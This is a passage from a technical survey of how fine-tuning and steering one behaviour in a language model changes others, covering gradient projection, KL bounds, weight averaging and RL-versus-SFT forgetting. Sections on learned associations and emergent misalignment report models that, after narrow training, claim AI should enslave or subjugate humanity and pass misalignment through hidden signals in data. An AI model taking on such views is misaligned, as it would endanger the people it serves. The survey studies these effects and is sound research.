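| With adapter barred from style features | 3.90 | 1.97 | 42.34 | 2.93 |
| Full fine-tuning with SimPO | 2.19 | 4.40 | 50.28 | – |

Arithmetic accuracy fell sharply under both the adapter and full fine-tuning, and the adapter's answers to open-ended requests were often incoherent. The rise in MMLU scores probably does not reflect new knowledge. A model that solves half of GSM8K should score well above chance on MMLU, so the original model may have been able to answer many of the questions but failed to give its answers in the expected form.

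Limiting the intervention to labelled features did not protect unrelated abilities. Ferrao and colleagues suspect that the features were entangled and that the adapter, trained without a KL penalty, pushed style features to extremes. Both explanations are plausible, and if they are right, the adapter is an imperfect guide to a DPO run with a low learning rate, which usually leaves the model coherent.

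### Steering and its side effects

In steering, a researcher adds a direction to the model's activations, or removes one, without training the model. The direction may be an SAE feature, but more often it is a difference in means, which is the average activation on prompts that show a behaviour minus the average on prompts that don't.

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, tested five steering methods on Gemma-2-2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They steered towards less refusal, less hallucination (made-up or contradictory claims) and less bias, then measured the effect on all nine areas of behaviour in their benchmark. If $y_d$ is the score on dataset $d$ before steering and $y_d'$ the score after, their two summary measures are

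$$\text{effectiveness} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{d\in P}\frac{y_d' - y_d}{1 - y_d}, \qquad \text{entanglement} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{d\in Q}(y_d' - y_d)^2},$$

where $P$ is the set of target datasets and $Q$ the set of all the others. Effectiveness is the share of the remaining gap that steering closed, so a rise from 80% to 85% counts as 25%. Entanglement is a typical size for the side effects. Squaring the changes stops gains and losses from cancelling. In the invented matrix from earlier, the side effects of positive-tone training were +5, +8 and −13, which average zero but give an entanglement of 9.3 points. The measure has a drawback, which is that noise also counts, so rerunning an unchanged model would give a figure above zero.

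As a side effect of steering, reasoning scores moved by less than 2 points on average, whichever behaviour the researchers steered. Scores for social behaviours, such as flattering the user, and for moral and political judgements moved by about 5 points in Gemma and Qwen and by more than 10 in Llama. The direction could depend on the model, as when steering against one kind of hallucination moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. A developer who checked only general ability would have missed most of the change, as with the models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained to sound warm.

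Gemma-2-2B was also difficult to steer. On refusal, the best methods closed more than half the gap in the larger models but not in Gemma. Four of the five methods made Gemma's hallucination scores worse on average.

By default, Siu and colleagues rejected any setting that changed the model's next-token probabilities on ordinary requests by more than 0.1 in KL divergence. Dropping this rule made steering more effective on refusal and hallucination but often more than doubled the entanglement. Steering only when a prompt resembled the target cases removed much of the added entanglement. For refusal, this was as effective as steering without the rule, with entanglement close to the default level. It worked badly for bias because the bias prompts looked too much like ordinary ones, so steering switched on when it shouldn't have.

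SAE features have the same problems. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues strengthened features that control refusal, which improved safety but weakened unrelated abilities. The choice of features strongly affects how well SAE steering controls the target behaviour. In response to an earlier benchmark where SAEs performed worse than simple methods, *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports results comparable to LoRA when researchers select and label the features properly.

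### A matrix of 67 behaviours

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, built full cross-effect matrices for Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B. They defined 67 behaviours, from brevity to detecting harmful intent, and made a steering direction for each. In Gemma 3 4B, 52 of the directions reliably changed their own behaviour, so its matrix has 52 usable rows and 67 columns.

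To fill each row of the matrix, the researchers steered the model at five strengths on 96 prompts and sampled four responses per prompt at each strength. Another model scored every response from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours. Each cell is the slope of a line fitted to one behaviour's scores against steering strength, multiplied by the range of strengths that left the text readable. One matrix required about 128,000 responses.

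After correcting for the number of comparisons, between a third and a half of the off-diagonal cells showed a significant effect. In the 4-billion-parameter Gemma, steering each behaviour changed about 22 others. The typical significant change was 0.20 to 0.25 points on the four-point scale, while random directions moved scores by about 0.007. The FPO experiment lacked this comparison with random directions, which shows that the side effects depend on the particular direction used.

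A single pattern explained about 64% of the variation in the matrix. It ranged from brevity at one end to behaviours such as taking the initiative and explaining at length at the other. A developer who pushes a model towards bare JSON pushes it towards brevity, so she might expect shallower explanations elsewhere. Length alone accounted for at most 19% of the measured effects.

In many pairs of behaviours, steering the first changed the second, but steering the second either didn't affect the first or changed it in the opposite direction. In the smaller Gemma, steering towards thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, but steering it to admit uncertainty made it less thorough. Across the three models, the two effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of the pairs where both were significant.

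A language model judge assigned the scores, and a second judge's scores matched them closely. But blind human ratings reproduced the first judge's ordering on only 4 of 15 main behaviours, so the overall structure of the matrix is more reliable than the meaning of any one column.

### Forecasting side effects

Ong and colleagues found that the cosine similarity between two steering directions is a weak predictor of whether steering for one behaviour, such as brevity, will affect another, such as refusal. Researchers often use this measure, which is 1 when the directions match and 0 when they are at right angles. It explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best of several refinements reached 23%. Cosine similarity is the same whichever behaviour is steered, so it can't predict asymmetric effects like those between thoroughness and uncertainty. Low similarity to the refusal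 direction also did not indicate that steering would leave refusals unchanged.

Their own forecast uses only text from the unsteered model. It needs a probe $r_j$, a direction that recognises behaviour $j$ in a later layer, and a matrix $W$ that predicts the later layer's activation from the earlier one where steering takes place. The forecast for steering behaviour $i$ with direction $v_i$ is

$$\hat M_{ij} = \langle W v_i,\, r_j\rangle.$$

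It propagates the steering direction forward through the model and measures how much of the result resembles behaviour $j$.

For a behaviour whose side effects were not used to build the forecast, the correlation between predicted and actual rankings was 0.35 in the 4-billion-parameter Gemma. Cosine similarity gave 0.15, and two halves of the real data agreed at 0.83. Among the largest predicted effects, the forecast got the direction right 68% to 78% of the time across the three models, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. Simply picking the behaviours that usually move was better than the forecast at finding which would move most, but it requires a matrix that somebody has already measured.

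*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) made a similar attempt for individual SAE features. For 300 features in each of four models, the paper measured how much steering one feature disturbed others in a later layer, relative to its effect on the output. It then tried to predict this disturbance from facts available before steering, such as how closely a feature's direction resembles its neighbours'. In Llama 3.1 8B, features predicted to cause little disturbance caused 26% less than those predicted to cause a lot. In Gemma-2-2B, the model in the FPO experiment, the difference was 4%, and the features predicted to cause little disturbance were no more consistent in their effects. Disturbing another feature may not change behaviour at all, so even the Llama result does not show that this method can predict lost French or weaker refusals.

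### Controlling sentiment at several levels of detail

SteerEval, a benchmark by Xu and colleagues, sets sentiment goals at three levels of detail: general tone, manner of expression and exact wording. The table shows the benchmark's combined scores, out of 4, for a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model.

| Method | General sentiment | Manner of expression | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.61 | 1.40 | 0.00 |
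| Instruction in the prompt | 3.18 | 3.39 | 2.99 |
| Difference in means | 2.92 | 2.68 | 0.08 |
| RePS, a direction trained on preference pairs | 3.21 | 2.53 | 1.64 |

A trained steering direction controlled general sentiment as well as prompting did, but it was much worse than prompting at controlling exact wording. Steering with the difference in means barely worked for exact wording. Success in steering a broad target such as positivity therefore gives little reason to expect control over something as precise as a JSON field.

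Stronger steering did not solve this. In tests on Qwen2.5 7B with other kinds of target, it made the model express general goals more clearly, but beyond a moderate strength the answers became less fluent and followed instructions less well. For the most detailed targets, which required particular wording, the model often failed to produce that wording even at strengths that had already made its answers worse.

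### What steering can say about training

Steering takes much less compute than training dozens of models, and it gives close control over the size of a change. The results above show that many behaviours are linked inside a model, so changing one changes others. Training adjusts the same model, so it may well be affected by the same links.

But training differs from steering in ways that could make its side effects larger or smaller. In Ong and colleagues' experiment, steering applied the same adjustment at every token of every prompt. Training can teach a model to behave differently only when a prompt calls for JSON, which would leave French conversation unaffected. However, training also changes weights throughout the model and can create patterns that no existing feature or direction describes. Ferrao and colleagues prove that their adapter's corrections have the same effect on a later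 layer as a low-rank weight update that varies with the input, but this doesn't show that a DPO run would produce the same corrections.

A developer can use a steering matrix to choose which behaviours to test first. Ong and colleagues have already measured this matrix for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma. To check how well it predicts the effects of fine-tuning, someone could use DPO to train separate copies of that model, each on one of a few behaviours from the matrix, and see whether training changes the same other behaviours as steering did.

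## Why training one behaviour changes others

Researchers have three main explanations for side effects. A model uses the same weights for many tasks, so a change that helps one can harm another. Training can also shift the model's outputs on prompts that the developer never meant to affect. And the model may have learned from its earlier training text that two behaviours go together, so training on one can make the other more likely. All three explanations can be true at once, but each gives a developer a different reason to worry about a particular capability.

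### Shared weights

Suppose the developer trains on a JSON loss, $L_T$, and also cares about a French loss, $L_O$. Each loss has a gradient, a list of numbers giving how fast the loss rises as each weight increases. Call these $g_T$ and $g_O$. One training step changes the weights $\theta$ by $-\eta\, g_T$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. For a small step, the effect on the French loss is approximately

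$$L_O(\theta - \eta\, g_T) - L_O(\theta) \approx -\eta\; g_O \cdot g_T.$$

If the dot product $g_O\cdot g_T$ is positive, the JSON step also improves French. If it is negative, the step makes French worse.

In a model with only two weights, let the gradients be $g_T = (3, -1)$ for the JSON loss and $g_O = (-1, 2)$ for the French loss. Lowering the JSON loss means decreasing the first weight and increasing the second, while lowering the French loss means doing the opposite. The dot product of the gradients is $-3 - 2 = -5$. With a learning rate of 0.01, one gradient step on the JSON loss lowers that loss by 0.10 and raises the French loss by 0.05.

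The developer can avoid this with projection, the correction that ConGrad makes when the gradients for two languages conflict. Removing the part of $g_T$ that lies along $g_O$ gives

$$(3,-1) - \frac{-5}{5}\,(-1,2) = (2,1).$$

The dot product of (2, 1) with $g_O$ is zero, so the French loss stays the same to first order. Protecting French halves the drop in the JSON loss, from 0.10 to 0.05.

Training on one task would barely affect an unrelated task if it moved the weights in a random direction, as Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) calculate in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*. If a model had 2 billion weights and its French depended on 1,000 directions, a random update would put about one two-millionth of its squared length into those directions, leaving the model's French almost unchanged. Side effects are far too common for real updates to be random in this sense.

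### Projection in safety training

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (a different group from the one behind SAVeR²) tested projection on real models in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026). They trained chat models on 10,000 safety examples in which the preferred response was a refusal. To represent general ability, they calculated one gradient from 200 examples of helpful answers and another from 200 examples of truthful ones. They removed the part of each safety update that lay along these two gradients, which they recalculated every 5 steps in DPO and every 30 in SFT.

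The table gives scores before training, after ordinary DPO and after DPO with projection. Resistance is 100 minus the StrongREJECT score, averaged over two ways of disguising harmful requests. SimpleQA is a test of short factual questions.

| Model | Resistance to attacks | IFEval | MMLU | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | 38.4 → 74.8 → 80.0 | 22.6 → 16.1 → 22.4 | 37.1 → 36.8 → 36.6 | 0.7 → 0.0 → 1.1 |
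| Qwen2.5, 3B | 43.1 → 59.8 → 64.4 | 54.7 → 52.5 → 52.9 | 65.4 → 64.6 → 64.5 | 1.5 → 0.4 → 1.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 44.8 → 63.6 → 72.6 | 64.3 → 63.2 → 63.4 | 73.5 → 73.4 → 72.8 | 3.3 → 1.6 → 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 56.6 → 97.7 → 85.9 | 67.3 → 41.2 → 63.8 | 71.1 → 66.2 → 71.6 | 1.9 → 0.3 → 3.1 |

Llama's IFEval score fell by 26 points with ordinary DPO and by only 3.5 with projection. But its resistance to attacks also rose less with projection, by 29 points instead of 41, so weaker training may explain some of the difference in IFEval. The smallest Qwen model is a clearer case, because projection nearly eliminated the loss on IFEval and the model still ended up safer. In the two larger Qwen models, ordinary DPO lowered IFEval and MMLU scores so little that there was almost no loss for projection to prevent.

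The theory doesn't explain why all three Qwen models resisted attacks better with projection. To first order, projection can only slow progress on the target, as it did in the JSON example. The table has no error bars, so it is hard to tell whether the improvement is due to chance or to some other effect of the method.

In the paper's headline result, projection raised the "average gain" from 33.98% to 42.74% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with SFT and then DPO. This figure averages relative changes across ten benchmarks, and most of the rise comes from a small absolute improvement on SimpleQA, where the model answered 0.53% of questions correctly without projection and 3.03% with it.

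The choice of reference examples also had some odd effects. When the same model was trained with SFT, 200 school maths problems raised its SimpleQA score from 0.79% to 3.44%, while the 200 helpful answers raised it only to 1.16%. A developer therefore can't assume that French examples would protect French best.

### Why the guarantee weakens over many steps

The calculation above assumes that the slope of the French loss is constant, but it changes as the weights move. Suppose the loss has a second derivative of 10 in every direction (an invented figure). One projected step then raises the French loss by 0.0025, a twentieth of the increase from the unprojected step. Ten steps in the same direction raise it by 0.25, a hundred times as much, because the error from assuming a constant slope grows with the square of the distance. Recalculating the projection before each step would keep the total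 increase to roughly 0.025.

When Sun and colleagues calculated the reference gradients only once, at the start of SFT, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 58.0 on IFEval, barely above the 57.3 it scored without projection. When they recalculated the gradients regularly, it scored 63.0. Common optimisers such as Adam also introduce error because they rescale each weight's update, which can restore some of the overlap that projection removed.

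Springer and colleagues prove that damage to a skill can grow with the fourth power of training time early in training, so doubling the training would multiply the damage by 16. They assume that the skill is very sensitive to changes along a few directions in the weights, that training starts out almost at right angles to those directions, and that the curvature of the training loss bends the path towards them. Movement along the sensitive directions then grows at least with the square of training time, and the damage grows with the square of that movement.

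Their experiments on Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 3B test a score for how much a model's weight changes overlap with the directions that matter for safe answers. They do not test the fourth-power law. With full fine-tuning, the score was clearly higher for harmful medical and financial advice than for ordinary data such as maths problems. But it missed one set of ordinary-looking instructions that had made the models more harmful, and it did not work reliably with LoRA. Computing the score also requires the trained weights, so a developer can't use it to choose data before a training run.

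*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence against a simple version of the overlap explanation. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 100 random examples from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, and its compliance with harmful requests rose from 6% to 76%. If conflicting gradients were the whole cause, training on examples with little conflict should barely have raised compliance. But after training on the 100 examples with the least conflict, the model still complied with 53% or 67% of harmful requests, depending on how the researchers measured conflict, so avoiding conflict at the start evidently limits the increase but doesn't prevent it.

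Refusals may be unusually fragile. Guo and colleagues measured how sensitive refusals were to changes in each block of weights. On average, the most sensitive direction accounted for 49% of the total sensitivity, compared with 27% for science questions. In a run like the one above, MMLU scores fell by 14 points while compliance with harmful requests rose by 69.

The shared-weights explanation predicts that fine-tuning will most harm capabilities whose gradients oppose the target behaviour's, and those that small weight changes can easily disrupt, even if their subject matter is unrelated to the target.

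### Drift in outputs

A developer can also measure how much the model's outputs have changed, without looking at the weights. If the outputs have hardly changed on a set of prompts, the model's average score on those prompts can't have changed much either.

To see why, take any score $s(y)$ between 0 and 1 for a response $y$, such as 1 for valid JSON and 0 for anything else. Let $P$ and $Q$ be the probabilities that the reference model and the tuned model assign to each response. Then

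$$\Big|\sum_y s(y)\,\big(P(y) - Q(y)\big)\Big| \;\le\; \text{TV}(P,Q) \;\le\; \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)}.$$

TV, the total variation distance, is the amount of probability that has moved from some responses to others. The average score can change by at most the amount of probability moved, which gives the inequality on the left. The one on the right is Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory. With a KL divergence of 0.02, the limit is $\sqrt{0.01} = 0.1$, or 10 points. For a set of prompts, the developer can use the average KL divergence in the same formula, because the average of the square roots is never larger than the square root of the average.

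The limit is close to the best possible. If a model's chance of producing valid JSON rises from 50% to 60%, and nothing else about its answers changes, the KL divergence is 0.0204.

However, the formula uses the KL divergence over whole responses, and training software often reports it per token. Over 200 tokens, 0.02 per token adds up to 4, and the formula then gives a limit of 141 points, which rules nothing out because the score can change by at most 100. To guarantee a change of at most 10 points, the average per token could be at most 0.0001.

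The limit also doesn't cover prompts outside the set. A model could have a KL divergence of zero on English JSON requests and still answer every French question in English. Mixing a few French prompts into the set doesn't help much. If they make up 5% of it, an average of 0.02 could come from a KL divergence of 0.4 on the French prompts and zero on the rest, which allows French scores to change by up to 45 points. So the developer has to measure KL divergence on French prompts separately.

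Keeping a model's outputs stable on the training prompts often limits unwanted changes on other prompts too. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, trained Qwen2.5 models on insecure code and on subtly harmful legal, medical and security advice. Such training tends to make a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Adding a penalty for KL divergence from the original model, measured only on the training data, substantially reduced those answers. But the penalty also made it harder to teach the models a harmless arithmetic task in which symbols had swapped meanings, such as a plus sign for multiplication, because it discourages any large change in the outputs, including the one the developer wants.

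Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, also found that KL divergence on the new task predicts forgetting on old ones, although they say the mechanism is unknown. Output drift is therefore more useful as a check than as an explanation. A small KL divergence on a capability's own prompts predicts that the capability is preserved, but output drift doesn't predict which capabilities will have a small divergence.

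### Learned associations

Training can also make a model do something new that nobody trained it to do. Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) produced this effect deliberately in *Behavioral Couplings*. They invented three characters with two behaviours each. Acaciawl loves owls and acacia trees. Quanquer is interested in quantum mechanics and aims to conquer humanity. Ducky explains science like a rubber duck and tells people to give up their human friends.

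For each character, the researchers trained models on 1,000 documents that described both behaviours, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary web text. The documents included encyclopedia entries, news articles and extracts from novels. The models learned only to predict the text, so nothing in this stage trained them to act like the character. The researchers then used SFT on 1,000 questions and answers that showed one of the behaviours, such as naming the owl as a favourite animal.

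After training on the documents alone, both behaviours stayed at or near zero. After SFT, the trained behaviour appeared, and the untrained one also appeared in 23% to 93% of responses across the three characters and two models. For example, SFT that trained a model only to talk about quantum mechanics also led it to say that its goal was to subjugate humanity.

The researchers ran two controls. In the first, a model given the same SFT without the documents never showed the other behaviour, so the questions and answers could not have taught it. In the second, they kept the documents but trained Qwen3.5-9B on a similar behaviour instead, such as loving eagles or being interested in chemistry. The character's other behaviour then appeared in 0% to 10% of responses, compared with 49% to 93% after training on the right behaviour, so further training on just any behaviour was evidently not enough.

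The second control is weaker for Acaciawl than for the others. The instructions for writing its documents said that anyone who prefers an animal other than the owl also prefers a tree other than the acacia. A model that had learned this would avoid acacias after training on eagles, even without a special link between owls and acacias.

The links could also form a chain. For Ducky, the researchers added documents about another character who discourages friendships and recommends whisky as a present for classmates. After being trained only on the rubber-duck style, the model recommended whisky in 64% of responses, and the equivalent figures for the other characters were 71% and 100%. A language model checked all 8,098 documents (except one, which the researchers read) and found none that described both ends of a chain. A developer looking for the source of such a side effect might therefore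 find no single document that links it to the trained behaviour.

General benchmarks showed little sign of the links. After the document training, the models' MATH-500 scores stayed about the same, and their scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell by at most 2.2 points.

These experiments show that such links can form, but not how often they form naturally. The characters were invented, the documents stated the links outright, and half of the text in that stage was about a single character. The models had 9 and 20 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for smaller models. There were only ten questions per behaviour, each answered ten times, and the error bars cover the variation between those answers but not between training runs.

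### Emergent misalignment

The best-known natural case comes from *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026). The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code and no warning to the user. The model then gave harmful or malicious answers to 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% before fine-tuning. Some answers included the claim that AI should enslave humans. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

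Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. Betley and colleagues conclude that the apparent intent behind the code matters, which fits the idea of a learned association. In a model's training text, people who secretly sabotage code probably do other malicious things, while teachers who write insecure examples mostly don't. Betley and colleagues also cite work with sparse autoencoders that found a "toxic persona" feature. Training on insecure code strengthened this feature, which was then active on prompts unrelated to code.

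Loss of safety training is unlikely to be the whole cause. Emergent misalignment also appeared in a pretrained Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, which had no such training to lose. (The researchers had to place their questions inside a web program, because this model answered everything with code, and they warn that the exact rates are unreliable.)

Other researchers have found emergent misalignment in models as small as 0.5 billion parameters, although it is usually more common in larger models. The GPT-4o model trained on insecure code gave more misaligned answers when the prompt told it to reply in JSON, probably because that format resembled its training data. The developer should therefore look for side effects in JSON answers as well as in ordinary conversation.

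*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that the cause is still in dispute. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the effect depends on seemingly minor properties of the data. In its experiments, a few good examples appeared to correct a misaligned model almost immediately, but this was largely because the two sets of examples had different response lengths.

A learned association between topics can't explain every case either. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a misaligned model wrote sequences of numbers, and the researchers removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. Training another model on the remaining numbers could still make it misaligned, even though ordinary text seems unlikely to link those numbers to malice.

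### Where the predictions differ

The shared-weights explanation predicts that side effects of small training steps are symmetric, which a cross-effect matrix can test. The dot product $g_O\cdot g_T$ is the same whichever task comes first, so if a small step of JSON training raises the French loss, a small step of French training from the same starting model must raise the JSON loss by the same amount at the same learning rate. Experiments by Dymkiewicz and colleagues showed that real side effects often aren't symmetric. Longer training can break the symmetry, as can measuring test scores instead of losses, but the more lopsided a matrix is, the less a single measurement of overlap can explain it.

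Learned associations can work in one direction or both. Training on acacias brought out the love of owls in every response, and training on the conquest of humanity brought out an interest in quantum mechanics in 97% of responses. But training Ducky's model to discourage friendships never brought out the rubber-duck voice. Hahm and colleagues suggest that the plain style of the training answers may have suppressed that voice.

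The explanations also differ on whether a change in framing should matter. If side effects come from associations, training on the same code should do different damage depending on why the user asked for it, and it did. The overlap explanation is consistent with this, because a different prompt produces a different gradient, but does not predict the result. The two explanations may still be compatible, since an association must be stored somewhere in the weights. Measuring the overlap between the owl and acacia gradients before and after the document training would help test this. If the documents created the overlap, the two explanations would be describing the same thing at different levels.

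Simple overlap between gradients may not be enough to explain why training one behaviour changes another. Hahm and colleagues steered a model towards one of a character's two behaviours after removing any part of the steering direction that pointed towards the other. At the best settings, the other behaviour still appeared in 60% to 80% of responses. This experiment used directions in the model's activations, not gradients, so it doesn't settle the question.

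Because different behaviours share weights, the developer's training on JSON could put arithmetic at as much risk as French. Before she starts, she could estimate the early risk to each by calculating gradients on a few hundred examples. Low KL divergence on French prompts would rule out a large change in French, but not in arithmetic. Training on JSON could also affect whatever the model associates with it because the two usually appeared together in earlier training text. That might be English field names or a curt tone, though nobody has tested either. It could also be something she has no benchmark for, like the extra factual errors made by models trained to sound warm.

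The developer can look for some of these associations without training anything. When Hahm and colleagues told the models trained on documents to show one behaviour, the other behaviour appeared in 45% to 56% of responses, and it never appeared in a model that had not seen the documents. She could tell her original model to answer everything in JSON and check what else changes, such as its language, tone and how often it refuses.

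## Comparisons of training methods that aim to limit forgetting

In 2022, OpenAI reported a significant alignment tax, a loss of existing abilities caused by alignment training, while developing InstructGPT, an early model trained on human preferences. OpenAI tried to limit the loss by mixing pretraining text into the training. A year earlier, Askell and colleagues found no significant tax, but they aligned their model by prompting it, which doesn't change the weights. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) recounts this history and compares the main remedies on a model with 3 billion parameters.

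### Averaging the weights from before and after training

Lin and colleagues started from OpenLLaMA-3B, used supervised fine-tuning to teach it to chat, and then trained it to be helpful and harmless with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In their main experiments, the model wrote 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, a reward model picked the best answer to each prompt, and they trained the model on those answers. They repeated this for ten rounds. As the reward rose, scores for reading comprehension and French-to-English translation kept falling. Commonsense scores rose at first and then fell.

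The remedies they tried included stopping early, penalising changes in the weights or the outputs, and training only LoRA's added matrices. These reduced the tax but also lowered the reward. The method with the best trade-off in nearly all cases was also the simplest, which is to average the weights from before RLHF, $\theta_0$, with those from after it, $\theta_1$:

$$\theta_{\text{avg}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1.$$

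In a separate comparison using PPO, an older reinforcement learning method, a larger KL penalty prevented some of the forgetting, but averaging prevented more at the same level of reward.

A simplified picture suggests why averaging can work. Suppose the loss on old tasks is a bowl with $\theta_0$ at the bottom, and the loss on the preference data is a similar bowl with $\theta_1$ at the bottom. Each loss rises with the square of the distance from the bottom of its bowl, so the averaged model has a fraction $\alpha^2$ of the damage and keeps a fraction $1-(1-\alpha)^2$ of the gain. Halfway between the two models, that is a quarter of the damage and three quarters of the gain.

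Lin and colleagues give a different explanation. They argue that the two models rely on partly different features, and that a model combining these features is less likely to fail because they rarely all fail together. Their proof covers only a simplified classifier, but one of their experiments supports the explanation. When they averaged only the first 8 of the model's 26 layers, the reward and the scores on other tasks both improved, which the picture of two bowls doesn't predict. They also found that a different $\alpha$ for each third of the layers gave a better trade-off than a single value.

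They recommend setting $\alpha$ to 0.2 and report that this doesn't reduce alignment performance. This is surprising because, under their formula, the averaged model keeps only a fifth of the change that RLHF made to the weights. In the picture of two bowls, it would keep only 36% of the gain. A developer should probably try several values instead of copying 0.2, which is easy because averaging requires no further training.

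### Why averaging failed in a later study

Harmon and colleagues tried the same kind of averaging on three released models with 7 billion parameters, combining each with the checkpoint it had started from. This did not reliably reduce forgetting. Adding even a small share of the earlier weights made Qwen2.5-Coder perform worse and OpenThinker3 much worse. OpenThinker, an earlier model in the same series, improved slightly overall but still lost some answers.

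They suggest two possible reasons. The first is that they merged only two checkpoints, while other researchers often merge eight or more. This can't explain the conflict with Lin and colleagues, who also merged two. The second, more plausible reason is that their models' weights had moved unusually far during training. Qwen2.5-Coder went through continued pretraining on a very large amount of code, while OpenLLaMA had a comparatively short round of preference training. Between two models whose weights are far apart, the loss may no longer be bowl-shaped, so averaging the weights can produce a model worse than either. Measuring how far the weights moved in both studies would help test this.

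The studies also had different aims. Lin and colleagues looked for the least forgetting at a given reward, while Harmon and colleagues checked whether the merged model answered general questions better than the fully trained one. A developer who runs DPO on a few thousand pairs is closer to Lin and colleagues' case, so averaging is worth trying.

### Does reinforcement learning forget less than SFT?

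Shenfeld and colleagues trained the chat version of Qwen2.5-3B on maths, chemistry questions and tool use. For each task, they trained dozens of models with SFT and with GRPO, varying the settings and using no KL penalty, and kept each method's best trade-offs between learning the new task and retaining old abilities. They tested old abilities on six benchmarks, including MMLU, IFEval and a coding test. These scores hardly changed as GRPO improved the model at the new task, but they fell with SFT, most sharply when the new task was maths, where even a small gain came with a large loss.

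Their explanation is that a task usually has many good solutions, and on-policy training tends to find one close to the original model. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in one wording 30% of the time, correctly in a second wording 10% of the time, and wrongly otherwise. If training removes the wrong answers and keeps the ratio between the two wordings the same, the model will use them 75% and 25% of the time, and its KL divergence from the original will be 0.92. If the SFT examples all use the second wording, a model that imitates them perfectly will also always answer correctly, but its KL divergence from the original will be 2.30.

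Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, reinforcement learning with a simple right-or-wrong reward ends at the perfect solution with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model. To test the link with forgetting, they trained a small image network to tell odd digits from even ones. KL divergence on this new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how far the weights had moved explained 34% to 58%. In the language models, it explained 71%. (The theorem and the measurements use opposite directions of KL divergence, but in the image network both predicted forgetting well.)

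The image experiment also showed that SFT can forget less than reinforcement learning. Shenfeld and colleagues worked out which correct labels would change the network least, used those labels for SFT, and got the best trade-off between learning the new task and forgetting. On-policy training therefore isn't the only way to stay close to the original model, although nobody can simply calculate the ideal training answers for a language model.

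### A weaker link with KL divergence

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Retaining by Doing*, that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They trained Llama and Qwen2.5 chat models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, MMLU questions and Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. For SFT, they used correct answers from a much larger Llama model. In a variant they call Self-SFT, the model trained on its own correct answers, all collected before training began.

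The table shows how much their two smallest models forgot. Each cell gives the average drop in points on other tasks, followed by the KL divergence from the starting model on the trained task.

| Model and trained task | Self-SFT | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, instructions | 6.9 / 52.4 | 26.2 / 61.1 | 1.6 / 2.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, MMLU | 34.6 / 39.3 | 28.9 / 48.4 | 0.3 / 4.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Countdown | 25.3 / 796.7 | 24.2 / 1,254.7 | −0.6 / 70.6 |
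| Qwen2.5 1.5B, instructions | 3.0 / 25.0 | 6.2 / 47.8 | 0.6 / 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, MMLU | 14.0 / 3.0 | 11.9 / 9.2 | 0.5 / 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, Countdown | 19.5 / 896.1 | 29.5 / 846.6 | 0.9 / 34.9 |

GRPO had the smallest fall and the smallest KL divergence in every row. But across all 18 results, the correlation between the two was only 0.52, so a straight line through the points explains about 27% of the variation. Chen and colleagues conclude that the relationship is not yet fully understood.

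Much of the weakness in the overall correlation comes from combining tasks with very different scales. Countdown training produced KL divergences in the hundreds, while Qwen lost 14 points after MMLU training at a KL divergence of only 3. Within each task, the correlation is 0.75 for instruction following and 0.90 for both MMLU and Countdown. These are rough estimates from six results per task, and they mostly reflect the gap between GRPO and the two kinds of SFT. In four of the six rows, the kind of SFT with the larger KL divergence caused less forgetting. KL divergence therefore seems useful for spotting a large change within one task, but a developer can't use a single threshold for every task or rely on KL divergence to choose between two similar runs.

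The losses also extended to ordinary conversation. SFT on Countdown cut Llama 3.1 8B's win rate on AlpacaEval from 41.6% to zero, whereas the rate was 42.0% after GRPO on the same puzzles.

Chen and colleagues then looked for the part of GRPO that protects old abilities. Removing its KL penalty had little effect on forgetting, except when they trained Llama models on instruction following. REINFORCE, a simpler reinforcement learning method, learned less than GRPO but also forgot little. The main remaining difference from supervised fine-tuning was that both methods train the model on its own current answers.

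This benefit may not require full reinforcement learning. In another experiment, the model wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data and was then trained with SFT on the correct ones. It learned the target about as well as with ordinary SFT and forgot little or nothing. Training on old answers in Self-SFT had not prevented forgetting, so developers who train a model on its own outputs should probably collect new ones as the model changes.

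### Retuning SFT

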